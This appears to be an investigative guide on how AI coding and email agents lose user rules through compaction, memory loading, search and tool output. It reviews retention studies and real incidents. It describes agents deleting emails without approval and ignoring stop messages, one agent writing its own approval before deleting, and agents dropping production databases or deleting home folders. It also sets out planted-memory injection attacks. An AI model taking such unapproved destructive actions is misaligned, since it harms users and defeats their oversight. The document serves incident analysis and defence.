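After compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and the agent's saved notes from disk. The system prompt is unchanged because it was never part of the history. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also re-reads up to five files that the agent read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path.

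The choice of files favours work in progress. Suppose the agent read a freeze notice from last week and has since edited five source files. All five were modified more recently than the notice, so the notice won't be among the files restored.

Some instructions don't come back automatically after compaction. The harness loads a path-scoped rule only when the agent works on matching files, such as everything in a certain folder. It loads a subfolder's own CLAUDE.md in a similar way. Both enter the message history when they load, so compaction summarises them with everything else. Anthropic states in the May 2026 version of its documentation that they stay lost until the agent reads a matching file again. It advises moving any rule that has to persist into the main CLAUDE.md, or removing the path restriction.

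Claude Code restores the skills (sets of instructions for particular jobs) that the agent has used, but only up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, dropping the oldest first. If a skill is too long, Claude Code keeps the start, so a prohibition at the end of the file is lost.

Anthropic says the summary keeps the user's requests, important code, errors and their fixes, and pending work, but warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Users can influence the summary through a "Compact Instructions" section in CLAUDE.md, or by naming a focus when they compact by hand. If they name a focus, the summary keeps what they named instead of what the model would have selected as important. For example, a user who typed "/compact focus on the auth bug fix" at one o'clock may have caused the summary to omit their own freeze instruction.

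OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) explains that OpenClaw summarises the older conversation and leaves recent messages intact. An order from a few minutes ago should therefore survive word for word, but one from the morning survives only if the summary includes it. Before compacting, OpenClaw can also run a silent turn in which the agent saves notes to disk. Inspect and Anthropic's tool-result clearing both warn the model to save important content first if it has a memory tool. In all three systems, the freeze reaches the notes only if the model thinks it is worth saving.

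### What OpenAI's compaction keeps

OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that only its own service can use, so investigators can't read it. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". It is hard to establish which messages also stay in the context word for word, because the documentation has changed and its current pages are slightly inconsistent.

An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Compaction*, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, stated that all prior user messages would be kept verbatim. The encrypted item replaced everything else: the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. By April 2026 the guide said only that the new context could "include retained items from the previous window", and the current version uses the same sentence. However, OpenAI's current technical reference,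 *Compact conversation*, describes the output as all the user messages followed by a single compaction item. It is safest to check the output itself, where any retained messages appear in plain text.

All of this applies when a developer makes a separate request to compact. OpenAI's servers can also compact automatically once the context passes a threshold the developer sets. OpenAI tells developers that they may then drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. If they do, the model no longer receives Maya's sentence as readable text, and whatever remains of the freeze is inside the encrypted item. Quite a lot may remain, since one developer in the forum thread asked the model about something in the compacted part and got an accurate answer. The developer also noticed that OpenAI's dashboard logs didn't show that compaction had happened.

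Tools can disappear as well. Automatic compaction preserves tools that a developer added partway through a conversation, but compaction that the developer triggers explicitly removes them, and the developer has to supply them again. An agent could therefore lose a "request approval" tool during a task without the chat showing why.

### One freeze in two places

Maya typed her freeze instruction into the chat at 09:00. Suppose she had instead written the same sentence in the project's main instruction file before the session began.

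| Process | Freeze typed in the chat | Freeze in the main instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation of the oldest messages | Among the first things to go | Stays if the harness sends the file separately from the history; goes early if the harness pastes it in as an opening message |
| Clearing of tool results | Stays | Stays, unless the agent opened the file with a tool and has no other copy |
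| Removal of reasoning | Stays, but the agent's thoughts about what it covers go | The same |
| Compaction | In Claude Code, stays only if the summary restates it; OpenAI may keep it word for word | Claude Code reloads it from disk |

The file is the safer place in Claude Code, provided that nobody has edited the sentence out by the time the harness reloads it. But the choice of file matters, because a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only when the agent reads a file in that folder. Suppose Maya put the freeze in a CLAUDE.md inside the database folder. At 10:00 the agent reads a script in that folder, and the freeze loads. At 13:00 the harness compacts the history, and the summary leaves the freeze out. At 15:02 the agent drops the table with a command sent straight to the database. The command doesn't involve reading any file in the folder, so it doesn't cause the harness to reload the freeze.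 To find out whether the freeze was reloaded before the table was dropped, the investigator would need a list of the files the agent accessed between 13:00 and 15:02.

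## How often rules are lost when the history is summarised

Something close to Maya's invented freeze happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started throwing emails away in bulk. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. In a post on X, which Willison reproduced on 23 February, she explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

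### What is known about the inbox deletion

The screenshot that Yue posted shows the agent's commands and her attempts to stop it. One command includes a comment describing it as the "nuclear option", for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. The screenshot doesn't show the summary, so the evidence for the compaction and the loss of the instruction is Yue's account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. The usual figure of "hundreds" of emails matches the agent's apology. By March a larger claim was circulating. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox.

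Yue wasn't certain of the cause either. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A leftover instruction could have pushed the agent to act even if compaction also removed her rule. OpenClaw keeps its summaries in the transcript, so the one from that session should show whether the rule was still there.

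The agent's apology doesn't show whether the rule was still in its context when it deleted the emails. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act until she approved, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer either way.

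Yue sent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent was already working through the inbox by then, so losing her earlier instruction can't explain why these messages failed. They may have been waiting in a queue, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot shows when Yue sent the messages but not when they were delivered.

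Some evidence suggests that the harness was at fault. OpenClaw treats certain short messages as a command to abort, and commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" is one of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. In the release notes for test version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list. Two of Yue's messages match these additions, so the version she was running probably handled them as ordinary messages. Her 6:02 message doesn't match any phrase in the notes, and according to the notes, the whole message must still match.

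### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation to measure how often the agent deletes emails without approval. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until the user approved. The mailbox contained about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. The agent had the technical ability to delete emails throughout. After compaction, a scripted user told it to carry on but never approved a deletion.

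The agent deleted no email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email after compaction in 30 of them. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

The sample is smaller than it sounds. The researchers ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and resumed each of the 20 summaries with five different phrases, such as "Continue." and "Go on." The rule survived in 25 sessions, which corresponds to five summaries. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 had lost the rule, which gives this breakdown:

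| | Deleted email | Deleted nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary lost the rule | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| Summary kept the rule | 2 | 23 | 25 |

The agent deleted email in 28 of 75 sessions (37%) after a summary that lost the rule, and in 2 of 25 (8%) after one that kept it.

This comparison is observational, because the researchers didn't choose which summaries lost the rule. Summaries that lost it may differ in other ways that also make deletion more likely. In the session the paper illustrates, the summary dropped the rule and also redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. Either change could have caused the deletions. With only five summaries in one group and 15 in the other, one unusual summary could also shift the rates substantially.

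Repeating the rule is a better test, because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule contributed to some of the deletions, but having the rule in the latest message didn't always prevent them. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote a statement that read like approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

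After compaction, the agent had also read more of the inbox and may have been readier to start deleting. The researchers didn't run any sessions past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so comparing sessions before and after it can't separate the effect of compaction from the effect of being further into the task.

### How many rules survive one summary

The same researchers built a larger benchmark to measure how often different rules survive summarisation. They wrote 15 standing rules, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and "use metric, not imperial", and inserted each into 150 long histories: 50 chats, 50 tool-using agent runs and 50 web research sessions. In the main test, the rule was in the first user message and the history was about 100,000 tokens long. A judge model then checked whether the summary still contained the rule. Its labels matched a human annotator's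 on all 50 summaries that both labelled.

On average, 17% of the rules survived. That number is the plain average of 24 results, which range from 0% to 98%. The six results from GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories of 220,000 tokens, average 50%. The other 18 average 6%, and six of those come from methods that don't write summaries at all and kept almost nothing. The summary prompt and the kind of history made a large difference:

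| Model and summary prompt | Agent runs | Web research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which seems to help in agent runs and research. The prompt did worse on the chats, each of which the researchers had made by joining about 128 separate conversations. It is hard to recognise that a rule from the first conversation still applies, and I doubt many people would notice either.

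Retention also depends on the length of the history and where the rule appears in it. On agent runs of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. Longer histories leave less room for each rule because the summaries barely grow. For 10,000 tokens of agent history, gpt-oss-120b wrote a summary of 533 tokens, and for 100,000 it wrote one of 631. In the longer histories, with OpenClaw's prompt, the model kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. An instruction like Maya's, given at the start of the day, is in the position where rules were lost most often.

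Calling a rule important helps a little. With OpenClaw's prompt, introducing the rule as "an important constraint" raised retention on agent runs from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule also helps, although most of the gain comes from the first ten repetitions.

To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers took six rules and let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to a request that tested each one. The model followed the rule in 28% of cases when it had never received it, and did little better, at 32%, when it had only a summary of a history containing the rule. When the researchers added the rule after the summary, the model followed it in 99.7% of cases.

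### Removing the rule and putting it back

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, supplies the controlled comparison that the inbox experiment lacks. Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine work, the user asks for something that breaks it, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program inspects the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen defines the increase in violations due to compaction as

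increase = *v*(*M*, [*C*(*H*), *r*]) − *v*(*M*, [*H*, *r*])

where *H* is the history containing the rule, *C*(*H*) is the compacted history, *r* is the forbidden request, and *v* is the probability that model *M* breaks the rule. The request is the same on both sides, so only the history changes.

Seven models attempted nine tasks three times each under every condition. With the full history, none of them broke a rule. With a summarised history, they broke one in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. When the history never contained the rule, the models took the action it would have forbidden in 47% of runs.

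These rates depend on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows a summary of 2,000 tokens should lose fewer rules at each compaction.

The most direct evidence that the missing rule causes violations comes from Chen's test of GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in 0% when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. It also broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so a moderately long context alone didn't cause the violations. The test covered only one model and a small set of tasks, but only the rule differed between the two summaries, so other differences in their content can't explain the result.

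Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summary. The GLM row supports this, because GLM's summaries led to few violations whichever model acted on them. But the acting model also matters, since DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Some harnesses use a cheaper model for summaries, so an incident record should name both models.

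Whether a rule survives also depends on how it reached the agent. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, because the harness preserved that message through compaction. The result for memory entries applies only to those summarised with the rest of the history, not to files that a harness reloads afterwards.

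Compaction had much less effect on rules that models tend to follow anyway. It raised violations by an average of 50 points for five organisational rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, but by 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A freeze until Monday is an organisational rule that no model could infer from training. Chen's safety norms include not dropping a production table, and compaction raised violations of that norm by 14 points. A model that has lost Maya's freeze may still refuse to drop the table because the action looks dangerous.

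### Coding agents and real sessions

Salle and colleagues tested agents on much longer tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message forbids copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. The summary prompt contains an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

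GPT-5.3-Codex nevertheless left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, keeping about 9% of them, and it left out all three in 80% of its summaries. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76, keeping about 41%. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51, keeping about 83%, and never omitted all three. A human who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with the judge model, and where they differed, the judge had usually been too lenient.

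Across the models, the average number of missing rules was 0.92 in the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Repeated summarising accounts for some of this increase, but the later averages probably also cover a different mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised its history only about five times per run even at the lowest threshold, so the later averages come mainly from the GPT models, which lose more rules from the start.

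The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries kept 81%, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge model. They dropped 6.2% of feature requests, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of exclusions such as "don't touch X". An agent can often recover a feature request by looking at the files it has already written, but it usually can't work out from them that the user wanted something left alone.

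These tests don't clearly show that losing a rule led agents to break it. Salle and colleagues write that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, but their breakdown by model supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of its 12 cheating runs on two of the tasks, the agent broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The two GPT models did so in only 1 of their 21 runs. In 15 of those 21, the first violation came after a summary had dropped the rule that was broken. However, these models drop most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing alone is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the violation.

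A closer comparison excluded runs in which the agent had cheated before compaction. It counted each rule between one compaction and the next as one case. Agents broke the rule in 0.6% of cases when the summary had dropped it and in 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that summaries had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that summaries had kept (19%). Both differences could be due to chance.

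These results are consistent with Chen's. In Chen's study, the user asks for the forbidden action immediately after compaction, so a missing rule matters at once. A coding agent may never have reason to use the internet again, so losing the ban may have no effect. To judge whether a lost rule mattered, an investigator has to look at what the agent was being asked to do when it acted.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

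The two headline retention rates come from quite different tests. The intermediate results help to show which differences matter:

| Test | Summaries by | History | Rules | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main benchmark | Mostly open-weight models; also GPT-5.4-mini | 100,000 or 220,000 tokens, often joined from separate sessions | Added to the first user message | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, GitHub issues | Open-weight models and simpler methods | About 104,000 tokens of real coding work | Written by the people who reported the issues | 1% to 29% |
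| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three larger commercial models | 160,000 tokens or more | Three bans in the first message | 9% to 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Models used in Claude Code | Sessions of varying length | Given at any point before compaction | 81% |

The choice of model probably accounts for much of the gap, since retention of the same three ProgramBench rules ranged from 9% to 83% depending on which model wrote the summary. Open-weight models kept at most 29% of the constraints in real GitHub issues, so using real data doesn't close the gap by itself.

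The studies also cover different kinds of rule. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requests, which summaries nearly always keep. Wang and colleagues exclude the task's main goal from their definition of a standing rule, and several of their 15 rules are unrelated to the work in progress. For estimating how often a freeze survives, the 63% survival rate of exclusions in real sessions is a better guide than the overall 81%.

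The placement of rules favours the real sessions, since a user may have given an instruction shortly before compaction. The scoring also favours them, because their judge accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, whereas Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict about whether the rule was present as an instruction. But many of the real histories were probably longer than 100,000 tokens, since Claude Code normally compacts near the limit of the context window, and the extra length should have made rules harder to keep.

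When the summary is unreadable, as with OpenAI's encrypted items, these rates allow only a rough estimate. Suppose one compaction has a 37% chance of losing an exclusion. In the inbox experiment, a violation was 4.7 times as likely after a lost rule as after a preserved one. With that ratio, if the agent breaks the exclusion after the compaction, the probability that the rule was lost rises to about 73%. With the ratio of 1.5 from the real sessions, it rises only to about 47%. These figures therefore don't establish whether the rule was more likely lost or preserved.

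### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking the model to preserve every standing rule in its summary helps, but many rules are still lost. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt, retention on the chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Storing the rules separately works much better. In the same researchers' system, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing rule to a list, which the harness attaches after the summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the kind of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Rules about actions, which include freezes, were captured least often, at 88%. The small model reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a freeze notice that the agent found in a document.

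Chen tested a similar method called pinning, in which the harness puts the exact text of each rule back into the context after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0% in all seven models. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. Chen also found that hostile text placed in the context could make summaries drop rules and could sometimes override pinned ones.

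Both methods need a way to remove rules. Wang and colleagues describe a list where new rules are added and duplicates ignored, but when a user lifts a freeze, the harness needs to delete the old entry or record the change. Otherwise the agent may keep obeying a rule that no longer applies. After the damage, Yue's agent used a simpler form of storage, saving her rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware.

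## What memory files, retrieved documents, tools and subagents told the agent

Saving a rule in a file, as Yue's agent did, protects it from a bad summary. But the file an investigator opens on Friday may not match the text the agent loaded on Thursday morning. Wiki pages, search results and folder contents change too, so the investigator needs to know which version of each text from outside the conversation entered the context, and when.

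### When memory files load

When Claude Code starts, it loads any CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and the folders above it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. It also loads instructions that the organisation or the user has set for all projects. It combines the files in order, from the broadest in scope to the most specific, and later files don't replace earlier ones. If the user's own file tells the agent to clean up unused tables and the project's file forbids database changes, both instructions are in the context. Anthropic warns that the model may then pick one arbitrarily.

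The text the model receives can differ from the text in the file. Claude Code strips HTML comments from a memory file before adding it to the context, so a freeze notice inside a comment wouldn't reach the model at launch. If the agent later opened the same file with its reading tool, it would see the comment. A memory file can also import other files, which can import more, up to four levels deep, and the investigator needs the right version of each. If the user once refused to allow imports from outside the project, Claude Code leaves them off and doesn't show the prompt again, so the main file may refer to a rule that the model never received.

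Claude Code delivers all this as a user message after the system prompt, so anyone who searches only the system prompt for the freeze will miss it.

The harness version can determine whether a rule loads. In June 2026, Claude Code did not load AGENTS.md, the instruction file for other coding agents, unless a CLAUDE.md imported it. By November, Anthropic documented that AGENTS.md files can load in place of CLAUDE.md. A freeze written in AGENTS.md could therefore be missing from a June session but load in November, even if the file had not changed.

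Loading a rule doesn't enforce it. Anthropic describes memory files as context for the model and recommends a hook for anything that must be blocked. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at set points. Project rules like those in the PocketOS deletion of 2026 can't stop a command by themselves.

### Which version the agent had

According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, an edit made to a Claude Code memory file during a session reaches the model when the user compacts the history or opens the file through the /memory command. Otherwise it takes effect in the next session. The context at step *t* therefore contains the version that was on disk at the last load before *t*.

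Suppose that Maya had put her freeze in the project's main CLAUDE.md instead of typing it into the chat, and that she did so after the session had started:

| Time | Event | File on disk | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The session starts | No freeze | No freeze |
| 10:30 | Maya adds the freeze in her editor | Freeze | No freeze |
| 13:00 | The harness compacts the history and reloads the file | Freeze | Freeze |
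| 14:00 | A colleague deletes the line | No freeze | Freeze |
| 15:02 | The agent drops the table | No freeze | Freeze |

Someone who opens the file after the deletion finds no freeze and may conclude that the agent never had one, even though it had been in the agent's context for two hours. Whether the freeze still applied after 14:00 depends on whether the colleague had the authority to lift it. If the agent had instead dropped the table at noon, the file would show a freeze dated 10:30, and the agent would appear to have ignored a rule it hadn't yet received.

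Teams usually keep the project's CLAUDE.md under version control, which saves each committed version with the time of the commit. But the file may have changed on a particular machine earlier or later than that. Maya could edit the file at 10:30 and commit it at 17:00, and a colleague's commit reaches her laptop only when she downloads it. Version control also leaves out personal files. Anthropic advises users not to commit CLAUDE.local.md, and the user's instructions for all projects are stored outside the project folder. For these files, the investigator has to rely on backups, the text editor's history, or the transcript if the agent made the edit.

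If a file was last modified before the agent loaded it, the current copy is the one the agent got. A later modification time shows only that the file has changed since then, not what it said when the agent loaded it. Copying or restoring a file can give it a misleading date.

Reconstruction is much easier if someone set up logging in advance. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's InstructionsLoaded event fires both at the start of a session and when a file loads partway through. A hook on this event can log which file loaded, when, and why. Because a hook runs an ordinary command, it could also save a copy of the file at that moment, which would settle most disputes about which version was loaded. Without such a log, the /memory command lists the files loaded in a session that is still open. But opening an edited file through that command can load the new version, so an investigator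 should copy the transcript first.

### Notes the agent writes for itself

Claude Code also keeps its own notes, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. The model decides what to save, such as build commands, lessons from debugging, or the user's preferences. Each project has a folder of notes with an index file, MEMORY.md. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, so a freeze recorded on line 230 would be on disk but not in the context.

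More detailed notes sit in separate files that the agent opens when it thinks it needs them. If the index has only a line such as "database rules: see database.md", the agent knows some rules exist but not what they are. The transcript should show whether it opened database.md.

The agent writes memory notes in its own words, which can change the meaning of an instruction. Maya's order, "no changes to production until Monday", could become "Maya prefers not to touch production during releases", which reads like a habit of hers and has no end date. The list of instructions should record the note separately from her order.

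It can also be hard to tell where a note was saved. According to the May help page, Claude Code adds a rule to a CLAUDE.md file when a user asks it to remember one, but according to the June documentation, it saves the rule to auto memory unless the user specifies CLAUDE.md. An investigator should check both. Auto memory stays on one machine, so a rule saved there on Maya's laptop won't reach an agent working on the same project in the cloud. But all working copies of the same repository on that laptop share one folder of notes, so a note from one session can appear in an unrelated one.

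### Stale and planted memories

A mistake saved in memory that lasts between sessions can cause harm long afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier interactions. It counts not only notes but also saved permissions, login credentials, lists of unfinished commitments, and triggers that set when an agent acts unprompted. Any of these can affect an action that looks unrelated to the current conversation.

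A stale memory is one that used to be true. The survey describes how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher, and nothing marks it as expired. For example, Maya might approve dropping old tables in a test copy in August, and the agent might save "Maya has approved dropping old tables". In December, the note would still read as general permission.

A planted memory is a note that an attacker gets the agent to save in order to influence it later. For example, the attacker might put text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to save "freeze notices in this project are out of date". The agent saves the note during one ordinary task, and the note takes effect weeks later, when the web page may no longer exist. Checking the current conversation for hostile text won't reveal the attack.

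To tell whether a note is sound, stale or planted, the investigator has to go back to the step at which the agent wrote it and see what was in the context then, because the wording alone doesn't show this. That requires a record of the session in which the agent wrote the note, the source it used, and whether a later process merged or shortened the note. Ding and colleagues call this provenance and list it among six properties that every stored item should have, alongside others such as who may use the item and whether anyone can undo its effects.

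Researchers have done comparatively little work on auditing how agents use stored information. A survey of 435 works, published in June 2026, found that they concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it, recovering from its errors or giving it up. Auditing is among the neglected topics, along with deletion and rollback. This finding is a qualitative judgement based on the survey team's own coding, and they describe their collection as a scoped map of the field, not a full census. I still expect many investigators to find a suspicious note with no record of what wrote it, because the survey's pilot test also found that current memory software omits some of the fields needed for oversight.

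### Search results

Agents also look things up in wikis, manuals and ticket systems, and on the web. Usually, a search tool compares the agent's query with an index of passages, ranks the passages and returns the top few. Only those passages enter the context, not the rest of the document, so the agent can miss a warning in the paragraph just before one of them.

Suppose Maya posted her freeze on the company wiki at 09:10 on Thursday and the search index updates every night. At 14:30 the agent searches for "which old tables can be removed" and gets five passages, none of them about the freeze. When an investigator repeats the search the next day, the freeze notice comes third because the index has been updated overnight. The new results therefore don't show what the agent saw. Searching for "code freeze" would be even less reliable evidence, because the agent never used those words.

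To establish what the agent received, the best evidence is the stored result of the search, with the exact passages in order. If that survives, nobody needs to run the search again. If it doesn't, the investigator has to recover everything that determined the result:

- the query as the search tool received it, since some harnesses rewrite the model's wording
- any filters, the ranking method and its version, and the number of passages it returned
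- the state of the index at the time, including which version of each document it held
- whether the harness shortened the passages before passing them to the model

The index is usually the hardest to recover, because most teams have no reason to keep old copies. A saved copy of the wiki page shows what the page contained at 14:30, but not whether the search returned it.

Some harnesses run a search before each model call and insert the passages they find next to the user's message. The agent didn't request the search, so a list of its tool calls won't show it.

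*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, includes search queries, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory operations among the records of a run. It distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it. A false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it, and the agent might have taken the same action without reading the document that supports it. So even if the agent's final report cites the wiki's clean-up guide, the guide may not be why the agent dropped the table. The survey also found few reports of logs built to reveal tampering. Such protection matters when the agent could write to the folder that held its logs.

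### What tool output leaves out

An agent learns about the system it is changing mostly from tool results, which can be incomplete or misleading even when everything in them is true.

A partial read is the simplest case. Many file-reading tools return a limited number of lines, and the agent can ask for a range. If it reads lines 1 to 200 of a deployment guide and the section on frozen databases starts at line 340, the transcript will show that it read the guide, even though that read didn't include the section. The investigator has to check the range. After compaction, Claude Code sometimes restores only a long file's path. The screen then shows "Referenced file" instead of "Read", which is easy to overlook.

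Other software shortens output before it reaches the model. One such tool, rtk, filters and compresses the results of commands, and reportedly cuts token use by 60 to 90 per cent on common operations in Claude Code. Most of what it removes is probably repetitive, but it could also remove something important, such as a warning that this is the production server. A user who runs the same command in a terminal sees the full output and may assume that the agent saw it too. The incident record should list any such filter and its settings.

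Success messages cause a different problem, because a command can finish without an error and still not do what the agent intended. An agent that believes it is connected to the test copy may take "12 tables dropped" as confirmation, although the message would be the same on production. An agent can also create the false belief itself. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI for a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's main folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real main folder by mistake. The users had given the agent full access with no sandbox, so nothing else blocked the deletion.

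For an action like this, it helps to compare what the agent had reason to expect the command would affect, given its context, with what the command actually affected, because the harm lies in the difference. The DataTalks.Club deletion and the loss of about 48,000 files in September 2026 both look like cases of this sort, though the evidence is incomplete in both.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

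Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering. On the night of 26 February 2026, his Claude Code agent destroyed the site's production database along with the network and servers around it. The database held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev published an account of it as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and later described it again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

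Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the incident depended on that file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on the list, so its effect depends on which state file is in the folder.

The events ran roughly as follows:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When the agent asked Terraform to add a few resources for a new website, Terraform had no record of the existing ones and started to create everything again.
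2. Grigorev stopped it. The agent explained that, as far as Terraform was concerned, nothing existed yet.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old.
5. The agent unpacked the archive, and the production state file replaced the nearly empty one. Grigorev didn't notice.
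6. The agent wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It argued that this would be cleaner, since Terraform had created the resources.

Running "terraform destroy" at step 6 removed the whole site, but the same command, run for the same reason at step 2, would have removed only the duplicates.

What had the agent been shown about the state file by then?

| Fact | Was it in the agent's context? |
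|---|---|
| Terraform started with an empty state | Yes, because the agent explained this to Grigorev |
| Production resources existed and had to stay | Yes, because Grigorev asked it to separate them from the duplicates |
| The archive held the old Terraform folder | Very likely, because Grigorev pointed it out for comparison |
| Unpacking replaced the state file | The agent issued the command, but only the tool output would show whether the result named the file |
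| The new state file listed the production database | Only if the agent opened the file or asked Terraform to list its contents before the deletion |

The last row matters most. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. If the agent used that option, a single command produced the list and deleted the database, so the model would have received the list only after the database was gone.

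The agent's stated reason is consistent with a false belief about the state file. The agent described the resources as ones Terraform had just created, which was true of the duplicates and had been true of everything in the state file an hour earlier. But the agent had unpacked the archive itself, so if that step was still in its context, it could have worked out that the state file had changed, even if no output showed this. In that case, the agent had both facts it needed but failed to connect them, and better output from the unpacking tool might not have helped.

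The two accounts differ on what Grigorev ordered. In the alexeyondata post, he asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. In the interview, he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. He also recalls agreeing to the destroy command, whereas in the post he didn't stop it. I would give the post more weight on the wording, because it appeared within about two weeks of the event and the interview is undated. If he did ask to see the list first, that request is especially important, because following it before running "terraform destroy" might have exposed the mistake.

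Even if Grigorev agreed, he thought he was approving the removal of duplicates. He blames himself, and points out that the agent had earlier advised him to keep the two sites' setups separate. That advice suggests the agent knew at the time that the project managed another live site.

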